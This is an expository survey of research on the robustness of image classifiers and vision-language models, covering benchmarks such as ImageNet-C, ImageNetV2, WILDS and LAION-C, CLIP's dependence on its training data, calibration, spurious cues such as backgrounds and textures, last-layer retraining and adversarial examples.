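Across 100 samples, the correlation between an activation's influence and its patch's overlap with the object was 0.062. In six larger models, with two ways of degrading the image, the correlation ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09. Some highly influential activations belonged to patches that did not overlap the object.

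The measure of overlap makes the result less striking. It divides the area shared by the patch and the object's bounding box by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One of the paper's main examples is an activation with an influence of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, so its patch could be entirely inside the object's box. Even if a patch is outside the box, its activation may contain information about the object, because attention mixes information across positions at every layer of the encoder. The result is a reason not to assume that an influential activation describes its own patch, but it doesn't show that the models answer from the background. Kumar S and colleagues describe the evidence from larger models as preliminary.

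### Whether the model could have used what a probe can read

If a probe can read "three" from an activation, that doesn't show that the model uses the number. It may not even show that the model could have used it, because the probe's designer chooses the position and the possible answers, and the probe learns from training examples how to read the activation. The model's later layers may not have learned to read it in a similar way.

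A model can also encode information too late to use it, because each layer can act only on what earlier layers have produced. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue that to answer a factual question about a picture, a model must first represent what the picture shows, such as a particular building, and then recall the fact about it. If the building becomes identifiable only after the layers that recall facts, a probe on a late layer would identify the building even though the model could not have used that information to recall the fact.

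Whether the model "could have" used a fact also depends on what is allowed to change. If its weights must stay the same, the best test is an intervention that leads it to the right answer without supplying that answer. By this test, increasing attention showed that the evidence was usable in only about a quarter of the errors where the probes found it. Further training makes much more of the evidence usable, but it shows what a different set of weights can do with the same image. The estimates of 84.4% and 70.0% fit this second sense of "could have" better. They are good reason to improve the language model's use of images, but weaker evidence that the existing model was close to the right answer.

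Osaka and colleagues point out that if blocking access to the image doesn't lower accuracy, the model may still be using information from the image. That information can reach the answer by another route, such as the activations at the question's tokens.

### Attempts at repair

Fu and colleagues tried to improve the prompt by adding up to ten trainable vectors and fitting them on 1,000 examples of each task, but accuracy rose only slightly and stayed far below that of the encoder alone. Retraining the language model helped more on most tasks than retraining the projector or the encoder, and it also reduced the bias toward certain letters the most.

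Zhou and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on edited pictures, which raised its accuracy on a set of VLMBias questions from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then transplanted groups of retrained layers into the original model. The middle layers alone raised accuracy to 24.3%, and most of the remaining gain came with the final 14 to 20 layers. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of edit.

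Putting the relevant facts into words can also help. In the counting tasks of Osaka and colleagues, a text that listed the objects' colours let the model answer just as accurately without further access to the image, but a text that left out the colours did not. On artificial scenes, the model also needed the image less once it had written down the relevant facts itself. The model must still get those facts right, because if it writes "green" for a red light, it will then reason from the wrong colour.

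In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tried self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate the activations it produces under better conditions. They applied it to a related problem, in which a text description would be easier to handle as a picture. The model must count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing made by a short program, which draws them line by line in shuffled order. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better with the finished picture than with the program. Given only the program, they did no better than the language models they were built from, and probes found no more visual structure in their activations.

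For the repair, the researchers made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The teacher received the picture and stayed fixed, while the student received the program. Training reduced the average squared difference between their activations at the position where the reply begins,

$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert h^{\text{student}}_\ell - h^{\text{teacher}}_\ell \rVert^2,$$

over all $L$ layers, after scaling each activation to length 1. Neither copy received the counting question or the correct counts. The student nevertheless became better at counting from programs and usually outperformed both the original vision-language model and the text-only one. The gains extended to programs with up to eight shapes, although training had included at most four, and the student's performance on unrelated language tasks barely changed. With worked examples in the prompt, the gains were modest.

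The experiment shows that a language model can learn to form more useful visual representations without being told the task. But it used only one artificial task and didn't test whether answers about real images improved, so it doesn't directly show how to fix a model that calls a red light green. A similar method for that problem might train the model so that its activations on the whole photograph match its activations on an enlarged view of the traffic light.

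## Testing image recognition under changed conditions

A network that names objects correctly in ordinary photographs may fail on the same objects in fog, at an odd angle or through a different camera. The direct test is to show a trained model images that differ from its training set in a known way and count its errors. Most such tests build on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, with a separate set for testing. Accuracy here means the share of test images for which the model ranks the correct class first.

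### Corrupted copies, fresh photographs and odd angles

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C, described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects that imitate weather or daylight, and four digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each is applied at five strengths, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the aim was to test how well a network handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

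Fog usually hides more than a change in brightness does, so they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at strength $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

ResNet-50, a later design, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its corruption error averaged 76.7%, so it made about three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet on damaged images. But most of that advantage was already present on clean images. Subtracting each network's clean error before dividing gives 105%, so corruption raised ResNet-50's error rate slightly more than AlexNet's.

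ImageNetV2 is a test set designed to differ as little as possible from ImageNet's own. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs by following ImageNet's procedure. They searched the same website, Flickr, for images uploaded at around the same time, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Classifiers' accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

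The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test set was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old set, because the newest models should then have lost the most. Chance could explain a difference of only a point or two. But Recht and colleagues restored the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate photographs, so a small difference in how people select test images can look like a large loss of ability. The new images aren't necessarily hard for everyone, since people do about equally well on both sets, according to a study cited in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020).

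ObjectNet's pictures, which come from crowd workers, show everyday objects with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Photographers usually keep these constant, but in ObjectNet a chair may lie on its side in a kitchen. The dataset has 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Some of the labels are questionable, but Taori and colleagues note that accuracy still drops substantially after allowing for that.

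### New hospitals, cameras and regions

WILDS is a group of datasets in which the shift between training and test data comes from a practical application. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used three of them. In Camelyon17-WILDS, a model judges whether a patch of breast-cancer tissue contains tumour. The test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training slides and may stain and scan tissue differently. In iWildCam-WILDS, a model identifies which animal, if any, appears in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the test photographs come from cameras in new locations. In FMoW-WILDS, a model trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classifies images from 2016 to 2018, and its score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

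Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. The theoretical bound on error in a new domain would allow two models with the same familiar accuracy to differ enormously on shifted data. Instead, most of the comparisons fell close to a straight line of the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b,$$

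where $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, turning 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. For 219 models on ImageNetV2, the line had an $R^2$ of 0.996, and for 162 models on the satellite images 0.984. In the cases they examined closely, a larger model, longer training or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

This regularity is useful because improving a model on familiar data usually improves it on other data too. But it was observed for particular shifts, and it does not hold for the hospital slides. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after averaging over ten training runs, and heavily altering the training images only reduced it. A hospital choosing between two models with equal scores elsewhere may therefore learn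 very little from those scores. On the animal photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, and the line for the latter fit poorly ($R^2$ of 0.536).

### Effective robustness

When the line does hold, it gives a fairer way to compare models. Suppose one model drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far a model lies above the line. If $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from the familiar accuracy, a model's effective robustness is

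$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}).$$

Over the range of models that Recht and colleagues tested, a straight line in plain percentages predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy well from ImageNet accuracy $x$: $\beta(x) = 1.11x - 20.2$. ResNet-152 has an ImageNet accuracy of 78.3%, so the line predicts $1.11 \times 78.3 - 20.2 = 66.7\%$. It actually scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. Its drop of about 11 points under the shift is normal for a network of its accuracy.

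Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. A model's resistance to artificial changes such as noise predicted its resistance to natural ones weakly at best. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The three they single out on the sets of newly collected photographs were between 1.1 and 2.1 points. A large training set didn't guarantee a gain, since one network trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the line.

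A model with high effective robustness can also be less accurate than an ordinary one. Some networks are trained to withstand tiny, deliberately chosen changes to pixels. On a test that takes the worst answer among neighbouring video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. Yet the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary ResNet-50, because they had lost so much accuracy overall.

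### Why CLIP seemed to break the pattern

OpenAI's CLIP models, which learn to match photographs with captions, were the first to rise well above the line. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with those for captions such as "a photo of a teapot" and picking the closest. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports a drop in accuracy of about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual 12. CLIP also did unusually well on ObjectNet and sketches.

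CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, which Fang and colleagues tested separately. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one network on the text and another on the class labels of the same photographs. Learning from text did not make the network more accurate on changed images than would be expected from its accuracy on the standard test. They also trained a network on 15 million captioned web photographs without any language model, using the captions only to search for class names. It performed about as well as a network trained in the style of CLIP on the same photographs. The choice of images explained nearly all of the robustness, and captions mattered mainly because they let developers use a more varied collection without labelling it by hand.

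The table applies Recht and colleagues' line to three CLIP models of the same size. The accuracies come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). LAION is a public collection of captioned web images.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, predicted | ImageNetV2, actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
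| OpenAI's 400 million images | 63.4% | 50.2% | 56.0% | 5.8 |
| 200 million LAION images | 62.1% | 48.8% | 54.2% | 5.4 |
| The same, plus ImageNet's training set | 68.7% | 56.0% | 59.7% | 3.7 |

Adding ImageNet's own photographs improved accuracy on both test sets, but the gain was larger on the familiar set, so the model moved closer to the line.

### Removing the drawings

Two explanations remained for CLIP's accuracy under changed conditions. Its varied training images might have taught it more general features, or they might already have included the supposedly new conditions. Black-and-white sketches, for example, are unfamiliar to a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that 3.1% of the sketches in the ImageNet-Sketch test had near-copies in LAION, a dataset of web images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's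 training set.

To test the second explanation, researchers found the picture in ImageNet's training set most similar to each test image, measured by the angle between their CLIP vectors. They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that picture was. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, down from 50.2%. An ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to reach only about 14%, so close matches explained a small part of CLIP's advantage.

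But this filter left many other drawings in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. The earlier study had pruned one collection for six test sets at once, yet at least 6.4% of its images were still renditions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million images confidently classified as photographs, and compared it with CLIP models trained on the same number of images of other kinds. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

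| 57 million training images | Tests with photographs | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they were left out of its training data. Adding them back was enough to restore that accuracy, as the middle row shows. The ratio between the photograph-only and random models stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, but nobody has repeated the experiment with 400 million, the number used to train OpenAI's CLIP.

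The later result directly challenges the earlier conclusion, but the measurements are compatible. After the first filter, a model could still learn what drawings look like from sketches of cats, learn what dogs look like from photographs, and combine the two to recognise a sketched dog. This ability to generalise goes beyond remembering close matches, but it still depends on having seen drawings. The photograph-only model also learned something that carried over to renditions, since a model that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

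The dispute doesn't extend to ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or a set of difficult photographs called ImageNet-A. On these, the photograph-only CLIP had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data, so drawings can't explain CLIP's advantage there. Web photographs may well include objects at unusual angles or in unusual rooms, such as chairs on their sides in kitchens. Neither experiment removed such photographs, and it would be hard to build a classifier that found them all.

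### Tests for models trained on the web

Blur, noise and compression are common in the web images used to train current models, so ImageNet-C is now a much weaker test of how models handle unfamiliar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that the average accuracy of large current models on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even as the corruption grew stronger. They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. Mosaic replaces each tile of a picture with a different photograph of similar colour. Stickers covers the picture with small patches cut from other photographs. The other four redraw the picture in bent vertical lines, shift bands of it sideways, scatter geometric shapes over it, or brighten and darken alternate squares.

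The models and 19 people sorted the resulting images into 16 broad classes, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over all strengths of distortion.

| | All six distortions | Mosaic | Bright and dark squares | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, best of the image models | 67.5 | 48.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| CLIP, large version, further trained on ImageNet | 57.8 | 52.6 | 98.6 | 22.4 |
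| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9 | 28.0 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

Li and colleagues see a reversal from a few years earlier, when people clearly outperformed networks on distorted images. The best models' advantage over ResNet-50 is too large to dismiss. But at full strength the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and they suspect that models then rely on what remains of the background. Doing so can raise scores on this test, but it works poorly for recognising a dog in an unusual place. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's, at roughly 0.15 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

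Many of the failures were avoidable because the images still contained enough information to be recognized. After further training on 336,000 distorted images, one CLIP-based model's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images with vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images with stickers.

Vision-language models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024, face a wider range of tests. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026) applies many visual distortions at several strengths to current model families. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) treats such results as evidence that these models can be fragile, but argues that the tests mostly measure perception. It adds meaningful distractors that could disrupt a model's written reasoning. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) covers classification, outlining objects and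 answering questions under natural variation, and concludes that image encoders still need more general robustness.

The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes another kind of test, in which a small edit to an image, such as adding extra legs to an animal in VLMBias, should change the model's answer but often doesn't. The survey also notes that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of questions systematically. A model that stays accurate on foggy images may still change its answer when the question is reworded.

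### What "out-of-distribution" means when the training data are unknown

To identify a distribution shift, researchers need to know something about the training data. OpenAI has not released the images that trained its CLIP models, and the makers of commercial vision-language models disclose even less. Researchers therefore often use LAION as a stand-in for web data.

Li and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that their distortions are unfamiliar relative to LAION. First, images like those in ImageNet-C are easy to find in LAION. Second, models make more errors on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Third, a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, computed from CLIP vectors, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C but only about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The second is weak by itself, because an image can be hard to recognize without being unfamiliar, for example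 if it was taken in near darkness. The third depends on CLIP, whose vectors may not capture every difference that matters to another model.

The CLIP experiments suggest that "out-of-distribution" is too broad a term. A sketch of a dog can be new to a model as an individual image, as a combination of subject and style, or because the training data contained no sketches at all. CLIP performed fairly well when the first filter removed the closest matches from its training data, but badly when the second removed the whole style.

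When a model's training data are secret, its failures are easier to interpret than its successes. If accuracy collapses on vertical lines, the model can't handle them, whatever it trained on, but high accuracy could mean either that the model generalised or that it trained on similar images. Publishing a test makes high scores harder to interpret over time, because later models may have trained on it. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but the dataset and code are public.

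### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

A loss of accuracy does less harm if the model also becomes less sure of itself, because a person or another system can then take over. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_k$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

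$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\big|.$$

This expected calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall figures but not in the sum. For a calibrated model to stay calibrated, its average confidence must fall as much as its accuracy. Suppose ResNet-152's confidence averaged 78.3% on ImageNet, matching its accuracy. If it stayed there on ImageNetV2, where accuracy was 67.0%, the calibration error would be at least 11.3 points. If a tumour classifier was 95% confident and 95% accurate at familiar hospitals, and kept that confidence at a new hospital where its accuracy was 50%, the error would be at least 45 points. Both errors are hypothetical and assume that confidence does not change with the images.

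Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network's confidence will react properly when conditions change. In the simplest case, with two classes, a network turns a score $a$ into a probability using the logistic function $\sigma(a)$. A score of 2 gives 88% confidence. If fog weakens the relevant activations and halves the score, confidence falls to 73%, as it should. But if a different scanner strengthens them and doubles the score, confidence rises to 98%, although the network has no more evidence than before.

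The main scores for ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and LAION-C count only right and wrong answers, so they don't show how often models are confident when they are wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich left the networks' probabilities out of a related stability test because networks differ so much in calibration. The blur experiments on vision-language models show that a model's confidence can stay nearly the same when relevant detail disappears, although many of those answers were still correct.

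Testing a classifier on labelled examples from the new setting is the surest way to measure the gap between its confidence and its accuracy there. With 400 independently chosen slides, a hospital could estimate the classifier's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points and compare it with the average confidence on the same slides.

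## Training experiments with misleading cues

Tests on changed images measure how far a model's accuracy falls, but they rarely show which cue the model relied on. To find out, researchers can design the training data so that they know how well each cue predicts the label. They then break the link between one cue and the label and check whether accuracy falls.

### When the background predicts better than the animal

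Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs that contain two cues. The background, grass or sand, matches the label in 95% of the training images. The animal's shape gives the right answer in 90%, because some animals are far away or half hidden. A classifier that used only one of these cues would score as follows:

| How often the background agrees with the label | Background only | Shape only |
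| --- | --- | --- |
| 95%, as in training | 95% | 90% |
| 50%, no better than chance | 50% | 90% |
| 5%, reversed | 5% | 90% |

On the training data, and on any test set from the same source, the background is the better cue by 5 points. Using both cues doesn't remove the problem. Let $b$ be +1 if the background suggests a cow and −1 if it suggests a camel, and let $s$ be the same for shape. If cows and camels are equally common and the cues go wrong independently, the best estimate from the training data is

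$$\log\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{camel})} = b\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} + s\log\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.94\,b + 2.20\,s.$$

When the cues disagree, this classifier follows the background, so it always gives the same answer as one that ignores shape. Its accuracy also drops to 50% and then to 5%. The shape affects only its confidence, which is about 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they don't. No classifier using only these two cues does better on the training data, so more photographs from the same source wouldn't help.

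### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set two cues against each other in a single picture. CNNs, or convolutional networks, were the standard design for images before transformers. The researchers used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They started only from objects and textures that all four of their networks recognised when shown separately. People and networks then sorted the mixed images into 16 classes. The shape bias is

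$$\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that matched the shape and the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Relying on texture seems to work well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the test images. The researchers then made Stylized-ImageNet by replacing each photograph's texture with the style of a random painting. The same design had a top-five accuracy of only 10.0% when trained and tested on these images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can learn to favour either cue.

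According to the rest of the paper's title, increasing shape bias "improves accuracy and robustness". *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports later measurements that cast doubt on that explanation. All four rows are versions of ResNet-50, and ImageNet-C is the set of corrupted test photographs.

| Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
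| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 20.5% | 76.8% | 42.3% |

The network in the last row beat the ordinary one on both test sets, although its shape bias was slightly lower. The network with by far the highest shape bias did worst on both. Stylized images evidently helped when they supplemented the photographs, but the gain may have come from the added variety rather than from a preference for shape.

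The shape bias score leaves out every image on which the answer matched neither cue, so a network that named the shape in 8 images out of 100 and the texture in 2 would score 80%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture contains its own contours. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) kept the conflicting texture on the object but removed it from the background. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images had raised it on the original test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance from language during training also shifts networks towards shape, but the paper relies on the same kind of conflicting image.

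Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture or colour instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much people and networks depended on each. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, though newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. The two papers' results are more compatible than their titles suggest, because a conflict test measures which cue a network follows when both are present, while suppression measures which cue it needs. Burgert and colleagues also found that reliance varied by field, with models for medical images relying more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

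### Birds in the wrong place

Waterbirds, a dataset from 2019, is a practical version of the cows and camels example. It combines pictures of birds from one collection with land or water scenes from another, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. The other 240 form two minority groups of 184 and 56 images. Average accuracy can be high even when a network fails on such small groups, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst.

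Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of the dataset in which the background matched the bird to different degrees. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version, then tested each model on ordinary scenes and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary scenes | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
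| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Every network recognised the birds well once the misleading cue was gone, including the one that had never seen a bird in the wrong place. The network in the bottom row, trained only on grey backgrounds, could not have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary scenes was only 75.2%. Some of the loss may therefore come from unfamiliar or distracting scenery rather than from a shortcut learned in this training. All the networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so they may have had useful features before they saw any Waterbirds images.

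The Dominoes dataset shows that a cue's ease of learning matters as well as its reliability. The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, which even a linear classifier can tell apart. The bottom half is harder to classify and shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half always gives the right label. In one version the top half does too during training, so a network can learn the training labels from either half. Networks trained from scratch on this version relied on the digit at the top, and their worst-group accuracy was 0% on test images whose halves disagreed. Shah and colleagues had found the same preference in 2020, and reported that networks sometimes ignore a complex cue even when it predicts the label better than the simple one.

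In the networks that relied on the digit at the top, a logistic regression on the features just before the last layer could still distinguish 7 from 9 and coat from dress with high accuracy. It did much less well on the hardest pair, cars and trucks. When the digit predicted the label correctly in 99% of training images instead of all of them, the regression could distinguish even cars from trucks with nearly the best accuracy possible. A few counterexamples were therefore enough for the network to learn the harder feature, but it did not always rely on that feature.

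### Retraining only the last layer

If the right features are present, the fault may lie in the weights that the last layer gives them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer and keep everything else fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small, separate set with equal numbers from every group.

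In the cow and camel example, the background would agree with the label in half of the photographs in the step 3 set. The weight on the background becomes $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$, which leaves only the term $2.20\,s$. The classifier is then right 90% of the time on any background.

On Waterbirds, the new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits of which only 1% show blond men, worst-group accuracy at recognising blond hair rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell by about 4 points on both. Some loss is expected, since the cow classifier also drops from 95% to 90% on its original data when it stops using the background.

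The new layer is in effect a linear probe whose output replaces the model's answer. Its success shows that the earlier layers had the features needed to identify the birds and that the original last layer weighted them badly. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), which found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from methods designed to resist misleading cues.

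The title's claim that retraining the last layer is sufficient is too strong as a general rule. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on stylized images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to only 34.0%, far below the 81.4% that came from training the whole network on them. Retraining the last layer also can't help much when the network never learned the needed feature, as with the cars and trucks when the digits were perfectly reliable. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but that the model remains susceptible to the misleading cues. One possible reason is that a single feature can respond to both the disease and the cue, so no choice of final weights can separate them.

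The method also requires someone to identify the misleading cue and label examples for it. A later version by Qiu and colleagues (2023) reduces this work by giving more weight to held-out training examples on which the original network had higher loss. Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the best layers to retrain depend on the kind of shift.

### How the remedies compare

Kirichenko and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on two image tasks and two language tasks. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "no" and "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, a model identifies toxic comments, and the misleading cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

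| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Discarding data until the groups are equal | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

During training, Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group the network currently performs worst on, so it needs group labels for the entire training set. Just Train Twice uses one network to find the difficult examples, then gives them more weight when training a second network. It doesn't need group labels for the training set, but like all the remedies here, it uses some examples with group labels to choose its settings.

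Discarding data until all groups are the same size works surprisingly well on images. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so this leaves at most 224 of the 4,795, but a network trained on those beats one trained on all of them by 14 points. Starting from ImageNet weights probably makes this possible. On MultiNLI, a text dataset, the gain was only 3 points, and Group DRO did clearly better than the alternatives.

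Invariant training is meant to work without labels for the misleading cue. It uses data from several sources to find features that relate to the label in the same way in all of them. Suppose the background matched the animal in 99% of photographs from one country and 91% from another, while shape indicated the correct animal 90% of the time in both. An invariant method should then keep the shape and reject the background. If the background matched the animal 95% of the time in both countries, the data would provide no basis for rejecting it.

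Ordinary training has often matched invariant methods in practice. One likely reason is that it already learns the features those methods are designed to find. Kirichenko and colleagues cite Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022), who found that ordinary training produced high-quality features for new domains and that training a last layer on data from the new domain gave strong results. However, this comparison is unfair to invariant methods, which use no data from the new domain.

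Broader training data addresses the cause of the problem. Increasing images of birds in the wrong place to half of the training set raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 91.9%, almost as high as retraining the last layer did. Putting drawings back into CLIP's training images restored its accuracy on drawings. In both cases the researchers knew what was missing, which is much harder to know about data from the open web.

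### Patterns that people don't notice

People can see backgrounds and textures, but an adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that it looks the same to them while a network gives a different answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether such changes exploit quirks of one network or real patterns in the data.

They call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label $y$, which is +1 or −1, so that

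$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

A useful feature is robust if it still predicts the label after the most damaging small change to the image, and non-robust if such a change can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally.

For the main experiment, the researchers altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each training image very slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

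In another version, all images in a given class got the same wrong label, so every dog was labeled "cat". The visible shapes predicted the training label perfectly but gave the wrong answer on every test image, like a background whose relation to the label has reversed. A network that had learned only those shapes would have scored about 0%. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint changes, and the patterns it learned must also occur in ordinary photographs.

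In the reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network that resists small changes. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was also fairly resistant, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the data rather than the training method.

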